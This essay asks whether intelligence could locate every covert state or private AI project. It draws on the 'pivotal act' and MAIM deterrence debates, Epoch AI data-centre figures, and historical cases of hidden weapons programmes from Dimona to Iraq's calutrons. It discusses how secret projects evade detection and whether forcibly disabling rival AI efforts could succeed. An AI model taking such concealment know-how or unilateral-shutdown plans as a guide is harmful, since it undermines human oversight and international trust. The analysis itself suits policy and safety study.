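# Finding covert AI programs: how far intelligence can locate every state and private project

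## What has to be found, and why completeness matters

A covert AI project is an effort to build advanced AI whose existence, location or true purpose is deliberately hidden from outsiders by its owner, which may be a state or a company. Governments have long searched for each other's secret weapons programmes, and they now watch each other's AI work too. The harder question of whether anyone could find every covert AI project comes from the debate about AI risk. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, to be capable of killing everyone if its builders fail to make it safe. A few of them have concluded that whoever first builds a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, which would require identifying every other project.

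### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such an intervention a "pivotal act". Arbital's reference entry, *Pivotal act*, limits the term to good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". The definition is deliberately strict because people are very tempted to stretch the term, as the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* warns. An act that slows rivals down by a month may be welcome, but it doesn't meet this definition.

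Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the reasoning behind the idea. The world can't simply decide not to build AGI, he argues, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that while very few actors have AGI, one of them must use it for a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world" (an unaligned AGI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). His usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models.

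Yudkowsky denies that he advocates burning the GPUs. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and says he chose it because none of the acts he knows of are politically discussable. Outsiders can therefore assess only a stand-in for an actual plan. One reason he dislikes the stand-in is the search it would require. The nanomachines that did the burning would have to "hunt down all the GPUs" in a very complicated open environment, and he thinks a system that could do this would be needlessly hard to align.

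Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to the whole approach. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) criticises plans for one AGI team to "forcibly shut down all other AGI projects in the world". He had heard dozens of people argue for this, at least a dozen of them seriously. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises with little change but denies that the conclusion follows. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. He also thinks the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it, because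 a team that plans to attack other projects will struggle to work with them, and rivals who learn of the plan will take bigger risks to build AGI first.

One commenter on Critch's post objected that governments have failed to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. The same commenter complained that Critch lists the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. That complaint seems fair, but the commenter gives no calculation for their own estimate that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by multiple orders of magnitude.

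Critch's objection is about who acts and how the intention affects them, so it would stand even if the search for rivals were perfect. But his alternative also requires a search. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes a scenario in which several states and companies install a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would knock out any infrastructure that appeared to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the operators would "monitor every computer in the world". A coalition of states would have more inspectors and a better claim to legitimacy than one laboratory, but it would still have to find the machines.

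### The completeness argument

A separate objection grants the disabling actor both its motives and its weapon, and asks about its information. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A shutdown of rival projects counts as a pivotal act only if, for years afterwards, nobody else can build a catastrophic AI.
2. Any capable project that survives the shutdown could go on to build one.
3. So the shutdown must disable every capable project.
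4. An actor can disable only those projects that it knows about and can locate.
5. So the actor needs a list of projects from which nothing that matters is missing.
6. Some owners will do their best to stay off that list.
7. So the shutdown works only if intelligence can produce a complete list in the face of deliberate hiding, and the actor can rely on the shutdown only if it has grounds for thinking the list complete.

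Defenders of pivotal acts can't easily give up premises 1 and 2, because they use them to argue against other proposals. Yudkowsky dismisses milder measures because, he writes, even if someone stops Facebook's AI laboratory, an open-source group may destroy the world a year later. A shutdown that missed the open-source group would have the same flaw.

Finding every project is also much harder than finding most of them. Suppose that ten capable projects exist and that a searcher has an independent 90% chance of finding each. On average it will find nine, which most intelligence services would consider a great success. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of a full list, it would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each project. Unequal odds make a full list even less likely for the same average success rate. If nine projects are certain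 to be found and the tenth has a 50% chance of staying hidden, the searcher's average success rate is 95%, but its chance of a full list is only 50%.

I think most defenders would agree that the argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. Much depends on what counts as "capable", since a small surviving project might be too slow to matter. An actor with a safe AGI might also search far better than any present intelligence service. But the most direct reply is to dispute premise 4.

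### Acting on a shared input

If every project depends on the same scarce resource, an actor can target that resource instead of the projects. Someone who destroyed all advanced AI chips would not need to know who owned them or what they were for. "Burn all GPUs" is an act of this kind. Another is for a laboratory to melt all the chip fabs (the factories that make chips) as soon as it has AGI, a half-joke that Critch kept hearing at community events.

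This helps the searcher, because disguising an organisation as something else does not protect it from someone who means to destroy every chip. But the actor must still reach all the chips, including any in a concealed building or in boxes in a warehouse, so it needs complete coverage of a type of object instead of a complete list of projects. It also needs a definition of that object, and one commenter under Critch's post bet that people would find ways around whatever definition of "GPU" the nanomachines used.

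Destroying chip fabs would avoid most of this difficulty, since a fab is much harder to overlook than a crate of chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a major power could choke off new supplies of top-end AI chips for months or even years, because their production is so easily disrupted. A blockade would not require a list of projects, but it would not affect the chips that customers already hold.

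The commenter who doubted the definition also expected governments to rebuild the chip factories and carry on, now with a grievance. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. So even an act against a shared input requires a search, which has to continue for as long as the ban does.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

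Hendrycks and Khoja were defending a scheme with more modest aims, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Each major power would make it known that it will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field). Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes. The threat is meant to persuade states to hold back or agree to inspections.

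A power cannot sabotage what it cannot find, so this scheme also depends on locating rivals, but it can still work if some are missed. If the searcher has a 90% chance of finding each project, a pivotal act has worse than even odds of success. Under deterrence, the same figure means that the leaders of every secret project face a 90% risk of losing billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and many would hesitate. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful. A state determined to press on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and the protection would also be evidence of its intentions. They add that the necessary data centres are "so large and heat-emitting" that owners cannot easily put them underground.

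Jason Ross Arnold is less confident in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, which describes two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent activity that the searcher takes for a dangerous one, as when American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and infer a dash for superintelligence. A false negative is a real danger that the searcher misses, such as a powerful new model design that nobody outside the country has noticed. Arnold thinks false positives could start a war, and a single false negative could give one country lasting dominance if the missed project was the leading one. He also worries that a sudden breakthrough might leave too little time between the first warning and the finished system. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years for that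 interval. They accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

A searcher who accepts weaker evidence will miss fewer real projects but accuse more innocent ones. Someone planning a pivotal act has reason to accept much weaker evidence. The extreme case is burning every GPU in the world, which, if it worked, would miss no GPU-based project but would also destroy an enormous number of harmless machines. A state that relies on deterrence can't accept anywhere near as many false positives, because its threats restrain a rival only if the rival expects to be left alone when it complies.

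### What a project consists of

A frontier AI project today needs chips, electricity, cooling, and buildings. It also needs staff, code, and somewhere to store the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, defines one H100e as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. When Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual sites, it compares chips on 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic. The leading data centre of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI put the capacity of the most powerful one in 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at 1.4 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100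 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI's count of the world's total had passed 15 million. A hidden site with the capacity of the leading data centre of mid-2024 would therefore equal less than 1% of that total.

Power is the other common measure, and figures for the same site can differ because they cover different equipment. Epoch AI distinguishes the power of the GPUs alone, the servers that contain them, all the computing equipment (IT power), and the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses (facility power). The 99 AI data centres in a July 2026 version of its database together had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of these capacities. Individual sites range from under 50 megawatts, enough for a small city, to over 1,000.

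Epoch AI estimates a site's power by multiplying the chip's rated power by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the rest of the computing equipment, then by the ratio of facility power to IT power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them has an IT power of about 127 megawatts and, at a ratio of 1.3, a facility power of about 166 megawatts. Each generation of chips needs less power for the same amount of computing, which leaves less for a searcher to detect. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at just over a million H100e on 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e, compared with nearly 1.3 for an actual H100.

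The parts of a project also differ in how easy they are to detect. Satellite images show large buildings and outdoor cooling equipment. A big electricity supply needs lines and substations or a power plant on site, and in many countries it also needs permits. Chips come from a handful of firms whose sales leave records, but once delivered they can be stored in any large enough room, where they draw no power. Staff leave traces when they change jobs, publish or stop publishing, and talk. Code and weights leave almost no traces. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that anyone can buy in a shop. An actor that destroyed every data centre on its list could still leave behind people with a copy of the weights, who would need only new chips to start again.

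### Four separate tasks

To find every AI project, a searcher has to learn that each one exists, locate it, establish what it does, and know that the resulting list is complete. People who ask whether intelligence could do this usually treat these tasks as one, but success at any of them is little evidence of success at the others.

Analysts often need a tip to learn that a project exists. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, other people's databases and social media posts. It then studies them in detail using permits and satellite images, which show a lot about a site's size and progress. Nobody announces a covert project, so the tip has to come from another source.

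An informant may know that a programme exists without knowing where it is. A project may also have several sites, or none of its own. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular data centre is sometimes secret. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, therefore warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

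That warning applies equally to what a project does. The same chips can serve chatbots to the public one month and train a new model the next, and the building looks the same from above. Outsiders can also misjudge an organisation they know well. Arnold's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company already known throughout the industry when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Senior American officials and many leading developers still said they were surprised, because R1 had taken much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models.

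A photograph or a defector can settle whether a given project exists, where it is and perhaps what it is for, but no single observation can show that the list of projects is complete. Epoch AI has this difficulty even with companies that mostly advertise their data centres. It cautions that many sites under 100 megawatts, which are less likely to attract reports, could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. Epoch AI has listed 99 sites, and to rule out a hundredth it would need to know how likely its methods were to find such a site if it existed.

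## How hidden weapons programmes came to light

Hidden weapons programmes that later came to light are the closest thing to a test of whether intelligence can find a secret project. Each case has three key dates: when the programme began, when an outside government first had firm knowledge of it, and when the public learned of it. The time between the first two is the detection lag. Intelligence services often keep what they know secret, so judging them by when the news became public makes them seem slower than they are. But outsiders eventually found every programme discussed here, so the sample is biased towards successful detection.

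### A reactor found in time

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. In a *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials explained how they knew it was a reactor, which Syria had begun building in about 2001, with North Korean help, to make plutonium.

From 2001 the Americans had information that people from North Korea's nuclear organisations were cooperating with senior Syrians. Analysts reread older reports and dated the cooperation to about 1997. By 2003 they judged from who was taking part that it was probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in Syria's Dayr az Zawr region. They then searched satellite images of the area and found a large unidentified building in a remote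 spot near the Euphrates.

Analysts had found Syria's reactor but couldn't tell that it was one. The building had no heavy electrical supply, massive ventilation or visible cooling system. Syria had put it in a canyon and added thin walls and a light roof, which disguised an outline like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Older satellite images didn't help, because the only good ones also showed a finished exterior.

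Photographs from inside the building settled the question in the spring of 2007. The Americans obtained dozens, taken at various stages of construction. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before its installation, and a pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods that matched the reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts compared the windows, doors and ducts with satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building. American officials would not say who had supplied the photographs. Journalists later reported that Israeli agents had copied them from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna.

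The photographs came barely in time. Syria finished the reactor's water pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. The reactor then needed no further visible construction, and the officials thought that only weeks or months of testing remained. If the photographs had come six months later, Israel might have had to choose between bombing a running reactor, which can spread radioactive material, and leaving it alone.

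The officials did not claim to know the whole programme. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it served a weapons programme, because they had found no other part of one, such as a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. They would not tell reporters where the uranium was to come from. When a reporter asked whether they were fairly certain that this was the only such activity in Syria, one official replied that they would keep looking hard.

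The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States kept its evidence secret for seven months after the raid to avoid goading Syria into retaliation. Outside analysts had little evidence during that time. When news of the photographs came out, the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk responded with "finally, some evidence" in *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008), a post that called the building the "Box on the Euphrates". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, asked whether anyone would put a nuclear site in open desert, under satellites, without anti-aircraft guns. But the building's best protection was that it looked unimportant, and guns would have drawn attention to it.

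### An industry missed for more than fifteen years

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders created the organisation later called Biopreparat to develop them anyway. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, its former first deputy chief, describes a state pharmaceutical agency with more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, assisted by several ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. Western governments had no firm knowledge of the programme until the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes defected in October 1989.

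American intelligence had long had clues to Soviet biological work. According to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*, a U-2 spy plane photographed a suspected test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, in 1959. In a 1965 study, the CIA noted that people seemed to live on another island downwind, which would make Vozrozhdeniye an odd place to test germs. It also noted that it had much less information about Soviet biological weapons than about nuclear and chemical ones, and suggested that the Soviet Union might therefore have no offensive biological programme. That inference works only if the CIA would probably have detected such a programme, and the agency admitted in the same study that it knew almost nothing about Vozrozhdeniye.

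A much stronger clue came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed biological weapons research and the Kremlin denied it. The Soviet explanation was tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, since anthrax infects livestock, and nobody could go and check. Even an analyst who was sure of the CIA's explanation would have learned only that one site in one city worked with anthrax, and nothing about a network of institutes that looked civilian.

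Biopreparat's laboratories were well disguised because much of their equipment also had civilian uses. A laboratory that develops a weapon from a bacterium needs fermenters, dryers and sealed rooms, and so does one that develops a vaccine against it. A satellite image would show the buildings but not which kind of work was done inside. The Soviet Union could also staff and supply the programme from within its own borders, so Biopreparat had no equivalent of the North Koreans' repeated visits to Syria.

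The defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the programme. On a trip to France he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Within hours British intelligence had verified his identity and flown him to England, where his debriefing lasted several years. The British press did not name him until January 1993, more than three years after his defection, and by then Alibek had defected too.

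Pasechnik and Alibek had both held senior posts and were among the best-placed informants a searcher could hope for, but their accounts still left part of the programme unknown. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the highest decisions were made, and a small directorate of the Soviet General Staff controlled the military part of the programme.

### Dimona, and the clues in the wrong files

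American officials had much of the evidence about Israel's reactor at Dimona but did not put it together. Israel signed a secret agreement with France in October 1957 to build a plutonium-producing reactor in the Negev desert, and was digging there by 1958. The United States did not firmly conclude that Israel was building a reactor until December 1960. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) includes American documents showing that officials had several earlier chances to find out.

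In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor. American intelligence assumed he meant a small research reactor that the United States was supplying to Israel, at Soreq. The State Department then filed the diplomat's report under research and development instead of nuclear energy. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, a material for reactors that run on natural uranium. A memo about the sale went no higher than the middle levels of two agencies. The CIA learned of the sale by another route in 1960 but did not see the memo until that December.

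The first known American report of Dimona itself came by chance. In late July 1960 an employee of the company that had installed the Soreq reactor told the American embassy that the French were building a much larger one near Beersheba. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive. The State Department sent the CIA's follow-up questions with "routine" priority. When the American ambassador asked about the building site during a helicopter flight in September, his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant. A French atomic energy official denied that his commission was helping to build a power reactor in Israel.

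Israel's secret came out through what foreigners saw and heard there. Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering, visited that autumn as a guest of Israel's atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed, and someone at a research institute mentioned that it expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Military attachés photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was clearly visible. On 8 December American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the complex. Newspapers reported the story within two weeks.

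An official post-mortem in January 1961 concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted the information they held. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, said that a U-2 had photographed the excavation at Dimona in 1958, that analysts judged it a probable nuclear site, and that President Eisenhower saw the pictures and did not react. Cohen and Burr leave open whether Eisenhower chose to look the other way. If he did, the analysts had found Dimona within about a year, and the later delay was political.

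The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues that the delay mattered, because American pressure on France and Israel soon after the project's launch might have ended it. The Americans also misjudged the site once they knew about it. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a report of December 1960 that correctly said Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. Every later American report that they know of treated the question of a reprocessing plant as unsettled until the late 1960s. Even the American inspectors who toured Dimona in 1964 got its purpose wrong. According to Haaretz, they concluded that its mission was peaceful for the time being.

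### Iran, North Korea, Libya and Aum Shinrikyo

Iran secretly built two plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in large groups. An exiled opposition group revealed the first plant, at Natanz, in August 2002, though American intelligence was reportedly already watching the site. Iran dug the second, Fordow, into a mountain near the city of Qom. In September 2009 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, that it was building another plant, and days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the location. American officials said they had watched the tunnels for several years before they were sure what Iran was putting in them.

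North Korea chose to reveal its uranium enrichment plant. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a modern hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a former reactor fuel building at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had photographed for decades. The United States had accused North Korea of enriching uranium in 2002 but had not located a plant. Hecker's hosts said they had started work on the hall in April 2009. He doubted that anyone could have finished it so quickly without earlier work at another site, so his visit also gave reason to suspect a second plant.

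British and American intelligence traced Libya's enrichment programme through its supplier, without first having to find a building. Libya bought the programme from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge designs and parts. The two countries' agencies had penetrated the network, and by 2000 the British thought Libya was probably one of its customers. In October 2003 the two countries arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up the programme that December.

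The private programme in this group belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and later turned to the nerve agent sarin. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and the police at first suspected a local man who had reported the attack. That autumn investigators found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil near the sect's compound. The police raided the compound in March 1995, two days after the sect attacked the Tokyo subway. American intelligence agencies later told the Senate that they had not been following the sect. Intelligence services routinely watch foreign governments, but they need a reason to start watching a private group.

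### How long detection took

The table lists the eight programmes by starting date. Several dates are approximate, and the lag depends on which event counts as the start. Dimona's lag is five years if counted from Israel's decision to explore a weapons option, three from the agreement with France, and about two from the first digging.

| Programme | Start | Size | What outsiders believed meanwhile | First firm knowledge, and its source | Public disclosure | Detection lag |
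|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | 1957 | One large reactor, with a reprocessing plant | Israel had only small research projects | December 1960: a contractor's tip, a visiting professor, attachés' photographs | December 1960 | 3 years |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1973–74 | Over 40 sites, several thousand specialists | Some illegal work was likely, extent unknown | October 1989: a defector | 1992–93 | About 16 years |
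| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | 1990 | A sect with its own laboratories and sarin plant | It was an eccentric religious group | Late 1994 to March 1995: soil samples and police raids | January to March 1995 | About 5 years |
| Libya | About 1997 | Parts for thousands of centrifuges, no working plant | Libya was probably a customer of Khan's | October 2003: a penetrated smuggling network and an intercepted ship | December 2003 | 3 years to suspicion, 6 to proof |
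| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | Halls for some 50,000 centrifuges | Iran wanted enrichment, site unknown | By August 2002: source not public | August 2002 | 2 years or less |
| al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | One reactor | Syria and North Korea were cooperating on something nuclear | Spring 2007: photographs from inside | April 2008 | 6 years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006–07 | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges | The tunnels had an unknown purpose | By 2009: source not public | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years |
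| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009, by its owner's account | About 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea might be enriching uranium somewhere | November 2010: an invitation | November 2010 | 1.5 years for the hall, much longer for the programme |

Five of the eight lags are three years or more, and the largest programme has by far the longest. Satellite images alone did not lead to the discovery in any of these cases, except possibly Natanz and Fordow, where the source is still secret. In the others, somebody talked, defected, sold something, left traces in the soil or let a visitor in. Imagery was most useful after such a tip, as at al-Kibar, where the tip named only a region and imagery located the building.

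The Soviet programme took the longest to come to light, and it had no foreign partner. Dimona needed France and Norway, Syria needed North Korea, and Libya needed Khan, and each partnership produced messages, shipments and visitors that an outsider could notice. Eight cases are too few to establish that foreign partners lead to earlier discovery, and the Soviet Union was also unusually good at keeping its citizens quiet, but a project that depends on outsiders does give searchers more places to look.

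### How accurate nuclear estimates have been

Famous cases are a poor guide to an intelligence service's ordinary performance, because press coverage and inquiries focus mostly on failures. American agencies could correct for this by scoring all their estimates, but Friedman (2013) says they have never done so systematically. Political scientists have tried to score the estimates using declassified documents, but their results appear to conflict.

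Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his calculations, summarised on the political science site Good Authority, the American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time and the German ones half the time. When the services erred, they usually missed progress, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

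Alexander Montgomery, also a political scientist, found more alarmism. He studied American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010), Montgomery concluded that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. He thought existing policy often distorted the analysis. For example, warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations with it worsened. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early conference paper from this research, describes the American record as uneven, with errors in both directions. Montgomery and Adam Mount later published a version as "Misestimation".

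The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Montgomery's figure counts countries and Bollfrass's counts estimates. If analysts judged a country correctly for twenty years and then made one serious mistake, that country could count as an error in Montgomery's study and as a long run of successes in Bollfrass's. An agency can also score highly just because most countries aren't building a bomb. Suppose an agency makes 100 assessments, 5 of which concern a country with an active secret programme. If it says "no programme" every time, it is right in 95% of them but misses every programme that exists. A disabling actor would need to know what share of secret programmes the agencies found, and neither study gives that figure.

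Scoring also involves judgement, as some British estimates of India show. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass's study of how three intelligence communities judged India and Argentina, counts only complete analyses that the agencies gave to senior decision-makers.

Early in 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but nearly useless. Later that year the British told ministers to expect at least six months' warning of a test, unless the test was merely a demonstration, but no warning came.

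Intelligence agencies can become more accurate with experience. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures. Agencies looking for covert AI projects, which are a new kind of programme, may therefore do worst in their first years.

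Later evidence can also undermine a judgement that intelligence overestimated a programme. In 2010 Montgomery still doubted the American claim about a North Korean enrichment programme, and that November Hecker saw a hall of centrifuges there. The discovery shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a real programme that nobody has found yet, though it doesn't prove that the warnings of 2002 were right about the programme's size at the time.

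### Comparing data centres with reactors and laboratories

A large AI data centre is easier to find from the outside than most of these programmes were. The al-Kibar reactor had no power lines, and Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for a pharmaceutical business. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 166 megawatts and must release nearly all of it as heat, which a false roof would not hide. If Syria had been hiding a data centre of this size, analysts probably would not have needed a tip about the region to find it.

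Its purpose would have been much harder to establish. Few countries have enrichment plants, and inspectors know where most of them are, so an unexplained hall of centrifuges is suspicious in itself. There are thousands of data centres, and nearly all of them do ordinary work. The photographs from al-Kibar were decisive because the tubes in the reactor vessel had no innocent explanation, but racks of AI chips nearly always have one. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as the particles of highly enriched uranium that IAEA inspectors found when they swabbed Iranian equipment in 2003. Training a model leaves no comparable residue. Biopreparat is a better comparison here, because vaccine factories use the same kinds of equipment as it did.

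Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies judged larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, and were more likely to misjudge programmes that also produced nuclear energy. They also did worse on programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though shipments should be easier to track than domestic work. Most countries import their AI chips, so this result is a reason to doubt that the supply chain will reveal everything about an AI programme. Imports may still help agencies learn that a programme exists, as they did in Libya, because the finding concerns how accurately agencies judged programmes, not whether they detected them.

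Nuclear analysts had help from international inspections, which AI analysts lack. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, even where inspectors checked only declared sites, because their presence made secret work harder to hide. Analysts could also infer which options a government wanted to keep from the commitments it refused to make. No treaty yet gives inspectors access to AI data centres, so analysts can infer very little from a government's refusal of such access today.

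Slow detection favours the hider. Syria spent six years building its reactor, and American intelligence took nearly that long to be sure what it was. When the United States identified Dimona in December 1960, it expected the first weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, or possibly 1962, which left a year or more for diplomacy. In 2024 xAI had the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre running about four months after work began at the site. A covert project that took twice as long to build and then trained a model for six months would finish in fourteen months, which is shorter than any detection lag in the table.

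## Lists of suspected sites compared with what was on the ground

Governments have several times had a list of suspected sites, much as a disabling actor might, and either bombed the sites or sent inspectors to them. Where people later visited the sites, they could count the list's false negatives and false positives.

### Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began a six-week bombing campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. One of its stated aims was to destroy Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons capability. Planners had had five months to prepare, with American satellites and reconnaissance aircraft concentrated on Iraq, and they had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing began.

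After the ceasefire the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. IAEA inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites that had been used in a nuclear weapons programme, and described sixteen of them as main facilities. The coalition's list at the start of the war had therefore included less than a tenth of the sites. Over 20,000 people had worked in the programme.

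Planners added targets as the war went on, and the number of known nuclear, biological and chemical targets rose from 23 to 34 in six weeks. By the ceasefire, coalition aircraft had hit at least five of the nuclear sites, though not always because anyone knew they were nuclear.

| Site | What Iraq did there | What American planners believed in January 1991 | During the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Nuclear research, at the programme's main centre | It was nuclear | Bombed |
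| Al Qaim | Extraction of uranium from ore | It was nuclear | Bombed |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment of uranium | They knew the site but not its purpose | Bombed as a "suspected" nuclear site |
| Ash Sharqat | A second electromagnetic plant, 85% complete | They knew the site, and apparently linked it to missiles | Bombed |
| Al Atheer | Weapon design and work on explosives | They did not understand its role | Bombed, after planners added it in the last days |
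| Furat | Production of centrifuges | It was a general industrial site | Not attacked |

Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were already numbered in the American military's database of foreign installations. Analysts had located both buildings but did not know what they were for, so they were not on the list of nuclear targets. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a Pentagon spokesman gave a similar reason for not attacking Furat, which the military had thought was "a general industrial facility". He also said that bombing had "neutralized" Al Atheer, though senior officials had told the New York Times that the coalition failed to knock it out. Inspectors had its main buildings blown up in 1992.

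Iraq's electromagnetic plants surprised the inspectors most. Their machines, called calutrons, send charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope about 0.6% more tightly, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them because they were so inefficient. Western analysts were looking for centrifuges and did not expect anyone to revive the older method. Inspectors later estimated that each of the two plants could have made 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. An American weapons designer who took part in the inspections thought Iraq needed about 35 kilograms for a bomb, which the two plants could have produced in 14 months at full capacity.

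Calutrons also need a great deal of electricity, but Tarmiya had no visible power supply to match. An underground cable brought power from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away, and the site needed no security fence because it stood inside a large military zone. Heavy electricity use therefore does not always reveal a site, and one with 100,000 H100 chips would need about the same amount of power. Tarmiya was easier to hide than a working data centre, however, because Iraq was still starting the plant up when the war began and it had never released the heat of full operation.

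The inspectors learned about the calutrons from an Iraqi defector, who described the method to American officials after the war, and from confrontations on the ground. In June 1991 they tried to stop a convoy leaving a military base near Fallujah, and photographed its cargo of calutron parts while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within days. In September a later team seized documents proving that Iraq had been designing a nuclear weapon to fit on a missile.

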